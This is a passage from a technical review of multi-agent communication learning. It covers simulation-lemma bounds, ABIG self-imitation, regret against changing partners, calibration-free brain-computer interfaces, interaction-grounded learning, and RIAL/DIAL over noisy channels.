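Suppose the partner model's error is at most ε in total variation for every state and message. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, if the only actions are "left" and "right", and the model gives "right" a probability of 0.7 when the true probability is 0.65, the error is 0.05.

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let D be the largest error, over all states, in the predicted value of some message policy. The error has three parts:

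- The expected immediate reward is wrong by at most ε, because at most ε of the probability is on the wrong actions.
- The same misplaced probability can lead to the wrong next state. No value exceeds 1/(1−γ), so this adds at most γε/(1−γ).
- The predicted value of the next state is itself wrong by at most D, which adds γD.

Together these give

D ≤ ε + γε/(1−γ) + γD = ε/(1−γ) + γD

and therefore

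D ≤ ε/(1−γ)²

This bound is a case of the simulation lemma, a standard result about planning with an inaccurate model, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to Kearns and Singh (2002). With the discount factor of 0.95 used in BuildWorld, the bound is 400ε and the highest possible value is 20, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.05. Estimating a single response probability of 0.7 to within 0.05, at two standard errors, takes about 340 trials of one message in one state.

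The simple bound overstates the damage from larger errors because it lets the same probability go wrong again at every step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected this by tracking how much the true and predicted distributions over states still overlap. For a partner model, their bound simplifies to

D ≤ ε / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γε)]

| Error ε of the partner model | Simple bound at γ = 0.95 | Tight bound at γ = 0.95 |
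|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10.3 |
| 0.10 | 40 | 13.8 |

The error from a partner model can reach the tight bound. For example, suppose the acting agent always takes a safe action that earns 1 at every step, but the model wrongly gives a probability of 0.05 to another action that earns nothing and ends all future reward. The guide therefore predicts a value of 9.7, but the true value is 20.

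A wrong prediction matters only if it changes the guide's choice. Lobel and Parr show that following the plan that looks best in a wrong model loses at most twice the prediction error. At ε = 0.01, this bound is 6.7 out of 20, assuming the guide searches perfectly.

BuildWorld gives a single reward of 1 for completing the task. If the episode ends on completion, the same derivation gives D ≤ 20ε. Since the maximum is 1, the threshold is again 0.05. Actual losses may be well below these limits, because the guide sees the result of every action and can correct a mistaken move with its next message.

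The bounds also require accurate predictions in every state, whereas behavioural cloning reduces the average error over recorded states. A second version of the lemma in the survey uses the average error but adds a term for the difference between the policy that collected the data and the one being evaluated. That term could be large for the guide, because it collects its data with random messages and then sends carefully chosen ones.

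### Why planning cannot rescue an unresponsive partner

Even a perfect partner model helps little if the partner barely responds to messages. Barde and colleagues tested this with two fixed partners, both untrained networks with random weights. The stochastic partner sampled its actions from the network's probabilities, and the deterministic one always took the most probable action. The guide had each partner's exact policy, so ε was zero.

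With the stochastic partner, the pair did about as well as an agent that acted at random. If the best message raises the chance of the right action from one in six to one in five, the chance of four right actions in a row is still only 0.16%. The deterministic partner was perfectly predictable, but it also failed because its actions varied too little from message to message. If no message makes the agent close its gripper when it is standing on a block, no amount of search by the guide will get it to grasp the block.

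The derivation above also quantifies this lack of influence. Suppose the partner's responses to any two messages in the same state differ by at most δ in total variation. Switching message policies then changes the partner's behaviour by at most δ in each state, so the best and worst message policies differ in value by at most δ/(1−γ)². To be controllable, the partner has to respond predictably to each message and differently to different messages, which it must learn to do.

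### A partner that keeps changing

ABIG keeps the partner fixed while the guide models it, which is impossible if the partner is a person who adapts continuously. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner whose partner changes in an unknown way. Both agents act, and they share a reward. The learner knows the dynamics and the reward function, but it sees the partner's full policy only after each episode. A guide fits this framework if the agents take turns and the state includes the latest message.

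The learner tries to keep its regret low. Regret over T episodes is the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single policy would have earned against the same sequence of partner policies:

R(T) = max_π Σ_t [ η_t(π) − η_t(π_t) ]

Here η_t(π) is the long-run average reward per step of policy π against the partner's policy in episode t, and π_t is the policy the learner used in that episode. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per episode approaches zero.

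In each state, the algorithm favours actions that had high values against the partner's recent policies. It counts the latest episode twice, using the second count as a forecast of the next episode. The simpler version discards its history every Γ episodes, which makes the learner's behaviour change abruptly. This could confuse a human partner, so the main version, ExpDRBias, calculates one policy from the last episode, another from the last two, and so on up to the last Γ, then averages these policies.

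A longer window gives the learner more data, but the data are more out of date. The two resulting costs grow as T × Γ^(−3/4) and ρ₂ × T × Γ, where ρ₂ is the largest change in the partner's policy from one episode to the next. If ρ₂ shrinks in proportion to T^(−α), a window of T^(4α/7) balances the costs for α up to 7/4, and the regret is

R(T) = O( T^max(1 − 3α/7, 1/4) )

With α = 1 and 10,000 episodes, the window and the regret are both about 190, or 0.019 per episode, if constant factors are ignored. But those factors can be large, because they grow with roughly the sixth power of the time it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the environment.

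The guarantee requires α to be greater than zero, so the partner must change more slowly the longer the run lasts. With α = 1, it can still replace its whole code over the run if it does so gradually. For α = 0, Radanovic and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm with low regret would also solve a parity-learning problem that researchers widely believe to be intractable. ABIG's acting agent retrains from scratch after each guiding frame, so it does not change slowly.

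Low regret does not guarantee a working code either. In the babbling state, every message policy earns the same reward, so the guide's regret is zero. Radanovic and colleagues rule out such outcomes with a smoothness condition, which requires the learner's half of the best joint policy to do reasonably well whatever the partner does. The two-goal game violates this condition because the acting agent might use the opposite code and always fail.

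Later work clarifies which of these limits come from computation and which from missing information. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, dropped the requirement that the partner change slowly. If the partner reveals its policy after each episode, the learner can achieve regret that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but the computation is intractable in general. If the learner sees only the partner's actions, it can fail even when the partner switches at random among a few fixed policies. In the worst case, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with episode length, on the order of 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) for 40-step episodes.

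*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) obtains a better result without seeing the partner's actions, by using a less demanding benchmark. Its algorithm adapts to the number of times the partner changes policy, L, and has regret of at most about √(LK) over K episodes. L stays small if the partner changes policy only between interaction frames. With 10,000 episodes and 16 changes, the bound is 400, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. But the benchmark is what the learner could guarantee against the worst of the policies the partner used in each state. If the partner ignored all messages early on, a guide could meet this benchmark without developing a code.

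Teammates that switch strategy during an episode are another difficulty. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) addresses this case, and compares the learner with a sequence of responses that may change a limited number of times. When the designer controls both agents, updating them in turn seems safer than updating them together. *Human Machine Co-Adaptation Model and Its Convergence Analysis* (2025) reports that simultaneous updates were more likely to make two agents' policies oscillate.

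A guide's messages can also influence how its partner changes. Ordinary regret does not account for this because it holds the partner's sequence of policies fixed. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, instead compare what the learner earned with what it would have earned if it had used another policy throughout and the partner had reacted to that policy. They prove that keeping this kind of regret low is impossible in general if the partner can remember the learner's whole history, but achievable if the partner has a limited memory, follows a fixed rule and responds similarly to similar policies. ABIG's acting agent discards its data after each frame, but it generates its next data with the policy it has just learned, so early messages can have lasting effects.

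ABIG's guide chooses messages that work best with the acting agent's current policy, without predicting what the agent will learn from them. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024), a mediator does account for learning when it plans. It steers agents whose learning rule is unknown but belongs to a known set of candidates, and it chooses incentives based on how the agents have reacted so far. The method would need changes for a guide that can only send messages.

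## How the acting agent learns without a reward, and how well the pair performs

A guide can achieve only what the acting agent's responses allow, so the acting agent has to become controllable. In the Architect-Builder Problem, it must do this without receiving a reward. In Architect-Builder Iterated Guiding (ABIG), it learns by copying its own earlier actions under the guide's direction, which Barde and colleagues call self-imitation. They justify this by assuming shared intent, meaning that both agents have the same goal.

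### From shared intent to self-imitation

The argument starts with the guide, which chooses messages to maximise its expected return G_A. The acting agent cannot observe its own return G_B, but assumes that it is the same:

G_B = G_A

If so, whatever the guide steers the acting agent to do is also good for G_B, so the acting agent can treat its own guided behaviour as a demonstration of the task. It learns from this demonstration by behavioural cloning, which the guide also uses to build its partner model.

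The guide steers well only if its model of the acting agent is accurate and its search is good enough. The acting agent cannot check whether they share a goal, and it would copy its own behaviour just as closely if the guide had a different goal.

Even when both agents want the same thing, "demonstration" is too strong a word for the behaviour the acting agent learns from. The guide sends the best message available given the acting agent's current policy, but that policy may be poor. If the best message triggers the right action only 20% of the time, 80% of the recorded actions are wrong. The acting agent sees no reward, so it cannot filter out these actions and trains on failed episodes as well as successful ones. Shared intent gives it a reason to copy the recorded behaviour, but a perfect copy would still be right only 20% of the time, so any improvement has to come from differences between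 the copy and the original.

### Interaction frames and the network reset

The idea of interaction frames comes from research on child development. Caregivers and children repeat the same routines, which seems to help language emerge, according to a blog post by the Flowers team, the Inria group that helped develop ABIG. In ABIG, the acting agent keeps its policy fixed during the modelling and guiding frames. It stores what it does in the guiding frame and trains on those records at the end.

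The acting agent trains a new network from random weights instead of adjusting its existing one. Barde and colleagues treat random weights as favoring no action over another. If the guide never sent a particular message during the frame, the records contain no examples of it, so the new network isn't trained to associate it with any action. The guide can therefore erase a bad association by not sending that message during a frame.

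In BuildWorld, this forgetting is probably less complete. The network has a separate input for each message, and the weights attached to an unused input do not change during training. But the rest of the network still learns what the agent usually does in each state, so an unused message is likely to trigger that usual action rather than a random one.

### Two messages and two actions

Barde and colleagues illustrate the process with a toy problem that has one state, two messages and two actions. One action wins and earns 1, and the other loses and earns −1. In the unfavourable starting condition, the acting agent wins with probability 0.2 on message 1 and 0.1 on message 2. Their example run goes as follows:

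| Round | Chance of winning on message 1 | Chance of winning on message 2 | Message the guide sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | Low | 0.5, after the reset | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5, after the reset | Below 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | Above 0.5 | 0.5, after the reset | 1 |
| 4 onwards | Rising | 0.5 | 1 |

In round 0, the guide sends only message 1 because it is the better of two bad options. The reset then raises message 2 to 0.5, making it the better choice. In round 1, the acting agent happens to lose more often than it wins, so it comes to associate message 2 with losing. Message 1 has by then returned to 0.5, so the guide switches back, and this time the acting agent happens to win more often. The guide keeps sending message 1, and the association grows stronger.

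With ABIG, the pair succeeded in all 100 runs from each of three starting conditions. In a second experiment, the guide sent random messages during training. For the final test, it knew the acting agent's exact policy and chose the better message. The pair then succeeded in 3 of 100 runs from the unfavourable start, 98 from an intermediate start (winning chances of 0.1 and 0.9), and all 100 from a favourable start (winning chances of 0.8 and 0.9).

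Guidance during training therefore makes the outcome independent of the acting agent's initial habits. However, the toy problem involves very little communication because the same action is always best. The guide ends up always sending the same message, and the acting agent remains undecided about how to respond to the other one. The experiment shows that an agent without a reward can learn a preference from a guide that has a reward, but a useful code also needs different messages for different actions.

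### Why the responses become more predictable

The last step of the toy problem, in which a slight preference becomes a firm one, needs an explanation. Barde and colleagues base theirs on entropy, which measures how unpredictable the acting agent's response to a message is:

H = −Σ_a π(a|m) log π(a|m)

They point out that the cloning loss, calculated on the policy's own samples, approximately equals this entropy, and conclude that minimising the loss also minimises the entropy.

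This conclusion does not follow, because training changes the new policy but not the recorded actions, which came from the old one. The average loss is

J = −Σ_a π_old(a|m) log π_new(a|m)

and it is lowest when π_new equals π_old. An agent that wins 70% of the time and has unlimited records of its behaviour would learn to win 70% of the time. Its entropy would not change.

With a limited number of records, entropy does fall on average. Suppose the acting agent wins with probability p, and p̂ is the share of wins among n recorded actions. The average of p̂ is p, but

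E[p̂(1−p̂)] = p(1−p)(1−1/n)

p(1−p) measures how mixed the responses are, and it is multiplied by 1−1/n each round. The toy problem uses 100 samples per round, so it shrinks by 1% each time. Over many rounds, p drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 1, where it stays because the records no longer contain any variation. Biologists call the same process genetic drift.

Drift is unbiased by itself, but guidance and the reset bias it toward winning. If the chance of winning on the current message falls below 0.5, the guide switches to the other message, for which the reset has returned the chance to 0.5. If the chance rises, the guide keeps sending the same message. The chance on the guide's chosen message can therefore reach 1 but cannot get stuck at 0, so ABIG would eventually succeed even if drift were the only source of change in the acting agent's policy. Starting from 0.5, this would take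 about 140 rounds on average with 100 samples per round, while the example run develops a clear preference within a few rounds.

Something else must speed up the process, most likely the sampling temperature. Barde and colleagues list a value of 0.5 for the toy problem but do not explain how they apply it. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power of 1/0.5 = 2 and rescale the results to sum to 1. With two actions, a probability of 0.8 would then become 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If the acting agent samples its actions this way and clones them, its preferences become stronger every round. Ignoring sampling noise, a probability of 0.55 would rise to 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and then 0.96 over four rounds.

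The results without guidance provide a test of these explanations. Under drift alone, the chance that a message ends up triggering the winning action equals its initial chance of triggering that action. From the unfavourable start, at least one message should therefore work in 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of runs. With a temperature of 0.5 applied in the usual way, the initial preferences would almost always persist.

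| Start | Successes expected from drift alone | Successes expected with temperature 0.5 | Successes observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 28 | About 0 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 91 | About 100 | 98 |
| Favourable | 98 | About 100 | 100 |

The observed numbers are much closer to those expected when the temperature is included. The remaining differences suggest some further randomness, perhaps from training the networks. In the toy problem, the increase in certainty seems to come mostly from how the acting agent samples its actions, rather than from the cloning itself.

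Barde and colleagues list no temperature for BuildWorld, but the acting agent's entropy falls there too, at a similar rate with and without guidance. Limited data could have a stronger effect here because the same state and message rarely occur together twice. The training data therefore usually contain only one action for each combination, and the network may learn to predict that action with too much confidence. The rule for ending training could add to this, because it depends on how often the network's top prediction is correct, not on whether its probabilities are accurate. No experiment varied the amount of data or the stopping rule to test this.

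A network that generalises between states can also improve without luck. Suppose message 1 initially triggers "right" in half of the states and "up" in the other half. A guide that wants the agent to go right sends message 1 only in the states where it triggers "right", so the agent goes right in every record of message 1. After the reset, the network is likely to extend this association to the remaining states. If the messages were random, the records would include both responses, and the network would learn to go right in some states and up in others. This mechanism would give each message a more uniform meaning across states, as the measurements in BuildWorld also suggest.

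### Success rates in BuildWorld

The standard version of BuildWorld is a five-by-six grid with three blocks. The agent and the blocks start each episode in random cells. The agent sees its own position, the state of its gripper, each block's position, and whether it is holding a block. It can choose from six actions, and the guide can choose from 18 messages. Only the guide receives a reward, when the task is completed.

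The four training tasks are to grasp any block, place any block in a given cell, arrange all the blocks in a horizontal line, and arrange them all in a vertical line. Barde and colleagues trained ten pairs on each task, using different random seeds, and compared them with two controls. One agent acted at random, and the other learned by self-imitation while the guide sent random messages, as in the toy problem.

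ABIG succeeded in more than 80% of episodes on all four tasks and did significantly better than both controls. The acting agent trained without guidance reached 77% on grasping (± 3 percentage points, two standard errors) but did much worse on the other tasks. Grasping any of the three blocks counts as success, so the guide can manage with a partner that responds well to only some messages. To build a line, the agent must pick up and release blocks in the right cells, and a single action that the guide cannot trigger is enough to prevent this.

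The comparison favored the unguided control because the researchers gave its guide the acting agent's exact policy during testing, whereas ABIG's guide has to learn a partner model. The difference between ABIG and the control therefore probably understates the benefit of guidance during training.

### Using the same code for other tasks

Barde and colleagues also tested trained pairs on tasks the pairs had not practised. Pairs trained on placing a block succeeded in over 85% of episodes on each of the other tasks, about as well as pairs trained on all four. Pairs trained on either of the line tasks succeeded in at least 65% of episodes on every task, but training on grasping transferred less well. The researchers suggest that placing is such good preparation because it is a component of building lines. Grasping alone never requires the agent to carry a block to a particular cell and let go.

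A harder test used a six-by-six grid with six blocks, and the guide had 72 messages. Pairs trained on placing completed that task in 96% of episodes. They then built six-block shapes, which they had never practised, in 85% of episodes.

These results mainly measure how controllable the acting agent has become. It does not know the goal in any of the tasks, so it has to respond reliably to each message whatever the goal is. The guide knows the new goal and plans for it with the help of its hand-made heuristic. The pair had not used its code for these shapes before, but the guide did not have to discover how to build them.

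### Whether messages or states determine the actions

To examine the codes, Barde and colleagues measured the mutual information between messages and actions:

I_m = Σ_m Σ_a p(m,a) log [ p(m,a) / (p(m) p(a)) ]

The researchers presented every message to the acting agent in each of 6,000 random states and recorded the probabilities of its actions. With six actions, I_m, the mutual information between messages and actions, can be at most log 6, or about 1.79 nats. It reaches this value if each message always triggers one particular action and all six actions are equally common. The researchers calculated I_s, the mutual information between states and actions, in the same way.

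In the placing task, both measures rose at first, with I_s higher. They crossed around round 25, after which I_m kept rising and I_s fell. Without guidance, both rose slowly and I_s stayed higher, so the acting agent relied more on what it saw than on what the guide sent. The Flowers team describes the final protocol as the guide suggesting actions to the acting agent.

I_m only detects codes in which messages have a similar effect in every state. Suppose there are two equally common states, and message 1 means "right" in one and "left" in the other, while message 2 means the opposite. The guide then has full control, but both I_m and I_s are zero, because neither the message nor the state alone reveals anything about the action. Comparing the responses to different messages within each state would measure control more directly. The high I_m in BuildWorld still means that the pairs settled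 on the simpler kind of code.

This kind of code makes the acting agent dependent on its guide. As its actions follow the messages more closely, it retains less knowledge of the task that it could use by itself. Barde and colleagues suggest that penalising the guide for each message might give the messages broader meanings. They also propose giving the agents memory so that they could develop feedback on past actions, like the "yes" and "no" of the human players.

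### What the experiments cost and leave open

ABIG needs a lot of interaction. At 600 episodes per round, a pair has completed 15,000 episodes by round 25, or up to 600,000 steps. The experiments took about 700 processor hours in total. Larger vocabularies help on the placing task, but they also give the guide more responses to learn. Barde and colleagues would like the agents to learn from older records as well.

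The unguided control shows that the guide's choice of messages during training matters. No BuildWorld experiment let both agents learn at the same time or kept the acting agent's network between rounds, so the contributions of interaction frames and forgetting there are unknown. The researchers also did not train an acting agent with the reward or let the planner act directly. Either comparison would have indicated how much of the remaining failure rate comes from having to learn a code without a reward. BuildWorld would be easy for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, as Barde and colleagues acknowledge, so success there is weak evidence that the method would work in harder environments.

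The amount of data matters most if the guide is a person. At three seconds per message, 600,000 steps would take 500 hours, and the person would spend half of that time sending random messages. Methods for brain-computer interfaces need far less interaction because they make stronger assumptions about the person and the task.

### Calibration-free brain-computer control

A brain-computer interface normally requires calibration, in which the user produces signals with known meanings so that the device can learn to decode them. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) removed this phase in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*. In their experiment, the user watched a simulated agent move around a five-by-five grid and judged each action as right or wrong. An unexpected or mistaken action produces a characteristic brain response called an error-related potential. The agent did not know which signals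 meant "correct" or which of the 25 cells was the target.

The agent solved both problems together by considering every possible target. For each cell, it worked out which of its past actions would have been correct if that cell were the target, and labeled the recorded signals accordingly. These labels should separate the signals into two distinct groups for the right target, but mix them for a wrong one.

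For example, suppose a corridor has five cells and the target is cell 5. The agent starts in cell 3 and moves right, right, left and right, and the user's signals are x, x, y and x. The table lists the labels that three possible targets would give these signals:

| Possible target | First move, x | Second move, x | Third move, y | Fourth move, x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
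| Cell 4 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Cell 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |

If the target were cell 4, the same signal x would sometimes mean "correct" and sometimes "wrong", so the agent can reject cell 4. But cell 1 fits as well as cell 5 if the two meanings are reversed. Grizou and colleagues recommend adding a "stop" action that is correct only at the target. If the agent stops in cell 3, the user responds with y, for "wrong". Stopping there would also be wrong if cell 1 were the target, but under that hypothesis y means "correct", so the agent can reject cell 1.

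Real brain signals are too noisy for such a clean separation. The method fits one normal distribution to the signals labelled "correct" and another to those labelled "wrong", then calculates how much they overlap. It combines these results over time and accepts a target once its estimated probability reaches 0.99. The agent also chooses actions that should help it tell the remaining targets apart. In simulations with recorded brain signals, it identified targets faster this way than by acting at random. An agent that always pursued the most likely target never identified one within 400 steps.

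Four people each completed five runs, and the agent found the correct target in all 20. It took 85 steps on average (range 47 to 157), or a little over four minutes at one action every three seconds. Calibration alone would normally require 300 to 600 examples. Once the agent has identified a target, it can label all the earlier signals and reuse them to find the next target. A follow-up, *Exploiting task constraints for self-calibrated brain-machine interface control using error-related potentials*, tested a related method with eight users, who had usable control from the beginning. The same principle works with other signals. *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) describes a demonstration in which people could open a virtual vault using arbitrary spoken words in any language.

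The method is much faster than ABIG because the agent knows the two possible meanings, has a finite list of tasks and knows how to carry out each one. ABIG's acting agent can work without this information only because its guide learns the agent's responses and adapts to them.

*Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (2026) also avoided calibration, in this case for cursor control through muscle signals, by training controllers on data from many people. These controllers moved the cursor along more direct paths than controllers calibrated for each user. Their completion rate was 1.8 percentage points higher, but this difference was not statistically significant. This approach relies on different people producing similar muscle signals for the same movement, so it would not help with messages whose meanings are arbitrary and differ from pair to pair.

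### Interaction-grounded learning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) drops the list of tasks. The agent sees a situation, takes an action and receives feedback, such as a gesture or a brain signal. A hidden reward of 0 or 1 influences the feedback, but the agent does not know how. It has to learn a policy π for choosing actions and a decoder ψ for estimating the reward from the feedback.

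The agent cannot simply look for the policy and decoder that give the highest estimated reward, because a decoder that interpreted all feedback as success would always win. Xie and colleagues instead compare the policy with one that is known to be bad, such as acting at random. Let V(π) be the policy's true success rate. Let h be the decoder's average estimate after a success and f its average estimate after a failure. If the feedback depends only on the hidden reward, the average estimate under π is

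V(π) h + (1 − V(π)) f

Subtracting the same expression for the bad policy leaves

L = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) (h − f)

If the decoder gives higher estimates after successes, a higher L means a better policy. But L can also be positive because both factors are negative, which happens when the agent deliberately fails and the decoder gives higher estimates after failures.

The number of actions determines whether the agent can rule out this reversed solution. With ten actions, only one of them right, choosing at random succeeds 10% of the time. A perfect policy and decoder score (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the reversed pair scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. With two actions, both pairs score 0.5, so this method could not solve the toy problem that ABIG solves every time. ABIG's guide already knows which action wins and chooses messages accordingly, so the acting agent does not have to work it out.

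In the experiment, the agent saw a handwritten digit and had to name it. The feedback was a picture of a handwritten 1 if the answer was right and a handwritten 0 if it was wrong, but the agent did not know what either picture meant. After 60,000 examples, it named 82.2% of digits correctly. An agent that received the reward directly reached 85.6%, and one that learned from the correct labels reached 90.6%. The 3.4 percentage point gap between the agents with and without direct access to the reward was smaller than the variation between runs.

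The assumption that feedback depends only on the reward is restrictive. If the feedback also reveals the action, a decoder could treat one action's signature as success while the policy always chose that action. With ten actions, this would score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, as much as the correct solution. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that works in this case, which is common in brain-computer interfaces. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) allowed different people to express satisfaction in different ways and separated dissatisfaction from indifference. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) gave the first performance guarantees for feedback that varies in this way.

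All of these methods deal with single decisions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to tasks with several steps, where the agent receives feedback only at the end. The agent first learns how to reach each possible final state. It then acts at random there and learns to infer from the feedback which action it took. If only one of ten actions succeeds, the agent can identify its action with certainty after positive feedback, but nine actions remain equally likely after negative feedback. The agent can use this difference to tell positive feedback from negative.

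The method's regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T episodes, so halving the average regret per episode takes about 16 times as many episodes. The original single-step method's regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), so it needs about eight times as many. The new guarantee requires most actions in a final state to fail, unless they all succeed equally often at a rate the designer already knows. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated task and on data from a booking service. They also describe 2025 work by Xu and colleagues on natural-language feedback, which assumes that the agent can reliably verify the signals.

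| Method | What the acting agent receives | What it relies on | Whether the sender adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABIG (Barde and colleagues) | A message before each action | A guide that shares its goal and can plan | Yes |
| Calibration-free control (Grizou and colleagues) | A judgement after each action | A list of tasks and a way to perform each one | No |
| Interaction-grounded learning (Xie and colleagues) | Feedback after each action | A policy that is known to perform badly | No |

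In interaction-grounded learning, the acting agent has to adapt to a fixed source of feedback. Xie and colleagues point out that a second agent that knows the reward could adjust its feedback to make learning easier, which would bring their problem closer to the Architect-Builder Problem. They left this for future work, and the 2026 extension still assumes that the way rewards produce feedback does not change.

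## Learning from a shared reward, over noisy and costly channels

If the acting agent receives the same reward as the guide, it no longer has to assume shared intent, and it can learn to avoid its failures instead of copying them. The guide can also learn by trial and error, without a model of the acting agent or knowledge of the environment dynamics. The main difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which choices led to the reward, because success requires both a useful message and a suitable response, and each agent sees only the combined result. If the guide sends a useful message and the acting agent misinterprets it, the low reward makes the guide less likely to send that message again.

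### Q-learning and gradients between agents

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced two early methods for this problem. Both use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step, it moves its estimate towards

r + γ max_a' Q(s',a')

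The difference between this target and the current estimate is the prediction error.

In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), messages are additional actions with their own Q-values. Each agent learns from the reward alone and treats the other as part of its environment. Deep Q-learning normally stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly, but Foerster and colleagues turned this off because old experience becomes misleading as the other agent learns.

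Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the two agents' networks during training by feeding the guide's message, as a real number, directly into the acting agent's network. Training can then calculate how a slightly different number would have reduced the acting agent's prediction error, and use this gradient to adjust the guide's network. After training, the guide sends 1 if its number is positive and 0 otherwise.

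The two-goal game shows why the gradient makes credit assignment easier. Suppose the reward is 1 if the action matches the goal and −1 otherwise, and the acting agent still chooses at random. Every message then earns an average reward of 0 for either goal, so RIAL gives the guide no basis for choosing one message over another.

Now suppose the acting agent's network predicts a reward of 0.1m for going right and −0.1m for going left, where m is the message and starts near zero. This slight dependence on m could come from the network's random initial weights. DIAL changes m in proportion to the prediction error multiplied by the slope of the prediction:

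| Goal | Action | Prediction error | Slope | Change in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Right | Left | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Left | Right | −1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Left | Left | +1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The rewards for each goal cancel out, but the changes in m do not. The message rises when the goal is on the right and falls when it is on the left, so the guide starts to distinguish the goals while the acting agent is still acting at random. Foerster and colleagues make the same argument with a slightly more complicated game. The gradient still needs a small initial slope, because the guide would have nothing to learn from if the acting agent ignored messages completely.

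In the experiments, all the agents could both send messages and act. One task was a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only through a light switch. They win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited the room. With three prisoners, both RIAL and DIAL found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, each prisoner has 4^88,572 possible policies. RIAL then did better than agents that could not communicate only when the prisoners shared one network. DIAL with a shared network learned fastest.

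The difference was larger in a task with handwritten digits. Two agents each saw a digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages, with no reward until the end. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

Foerster and colleagues found that DIAL also needed noise to perform well. A real number can carry many distinctions in small differences, but these disappear when the guide has to send 0 or 1. Adding random noise to the messages during training made small differences unreadable and pushed the numbers into two well-separated groups.

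DIAL requires agents to train together and pass gradients between their networks. This is feasible in a simulator, impossible with a human partner, and difficult over an unmodelled radio channel. RIAL does not require this, because each agent needs only its own observations and the reward.

### A guide, a scout and a noisy channel

Tung and colleagues used a separate Q-learner for each agent. The guide sees the whole grid, while the scout sees only the output of an unreliable channel. The scout can move one or two cells in any of eight directions, so it has 16 actions. A move that would leave the grid has no effect.

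At each step, the guide sends a seven-bit message, and the channel flips each bit with a fixed probability. The guide's Q-network estimates the value of sending each of the 128 possible messages in the current state. The scout's Q-network estimates the value of each action given the message it receives. Neither agent has a model of the channel, so both have to learn its effects from the reward. The agents trained for 500,000 episodes. The researchers kept the store of past experience, which Foerster and colleagues had dropped, and the agents still learned a working code.

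The alternative is to solve the two problems separately. Tung and colleagues trained a single agent on the grid without a channel, then transmitted its chosen actions with a standard error-correcting code. Four bits are enough to name 16 actions, and the (7,4) Hamming code adds three check bits, which allow the receiver to correct any single flipped bit. If the channel flips each bit with probability 0.2, the chance of at most one flip is

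0.8⁷ + 7 × 0.2 × 0.8⁶ = 0.58

The scout would therefore receive the wrong action 42% of the time.

The jointly trained pair reached the treasure in fewer steps on average than the separately designed system. This held for the bit-flipping channel, a channel that adds random noise to the signal, and one with occasional bursts of stronger noise. The jointly trained pair also did slightly better when the scout's own moves sometimes went wrong.

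Learning the two parts jointly worked better than learning them separately, but neither system did as well as a third, which calculated the shortest path exactly and sent each move with the Hamming code. Tung and colleagues attribute the learned systems' shortfall to the limits of their Q-networks and the difficulty of learning with noise. The third system's method requires a task where the designer can calculate the best actions.

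### Why the learned code makes cheaper mistakes

The Hamming code's design does not account for how harmful each error is. In the treasure hunt, a move in nearly the right direction delays the scout much less than a move in the opposite direction. Suppose the best action takes the scout two cells closer to a distant treasure, and the scout receives the wrong action 20% of the time. If its mistakes still take it one cell closer, its average progress is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 cells per step. If they take it two cells further away, its average progress at the same error rate is only 1.2 cells per step, and it needs about 50% more steps.

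Joint training takes these costs into account because both agents learn from the return. The guide estimates a message's value by averaging over everything that can happen to it in the channel, so the guide favours messages that still produce useful moves after likely errors. The scout estimates an action's value by averaging over all the situations in which it might have received the same seven bits. If those bits could mean "two cells left" or either of the leftward diagonals, moving one cell left may be the best choice, even if the guide would never have recommended it.

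In an example from Tung and colleagues, the best move was two cells in a straight line. The channel flipped two of the seven bits, and the scout moved one cell diagonally, only 45 degrees off the intended direction. With the Hamming code, a similar error produced a very different move, and the scout needed an extra step.

The researchers also gave similar actions similar four-bit names before applying the Hamming code. This helped, but the Hamming code undoes part of the benefit. When the channel flips two bits, the receiver "corrects" the word to the wrong valid one, and the resulting name differs from the right one by a single bit in only three of seven cases. The Hamming code also assigns exactly eight of the 128 possible received words to each action, while the learned code divided them very unevenly.

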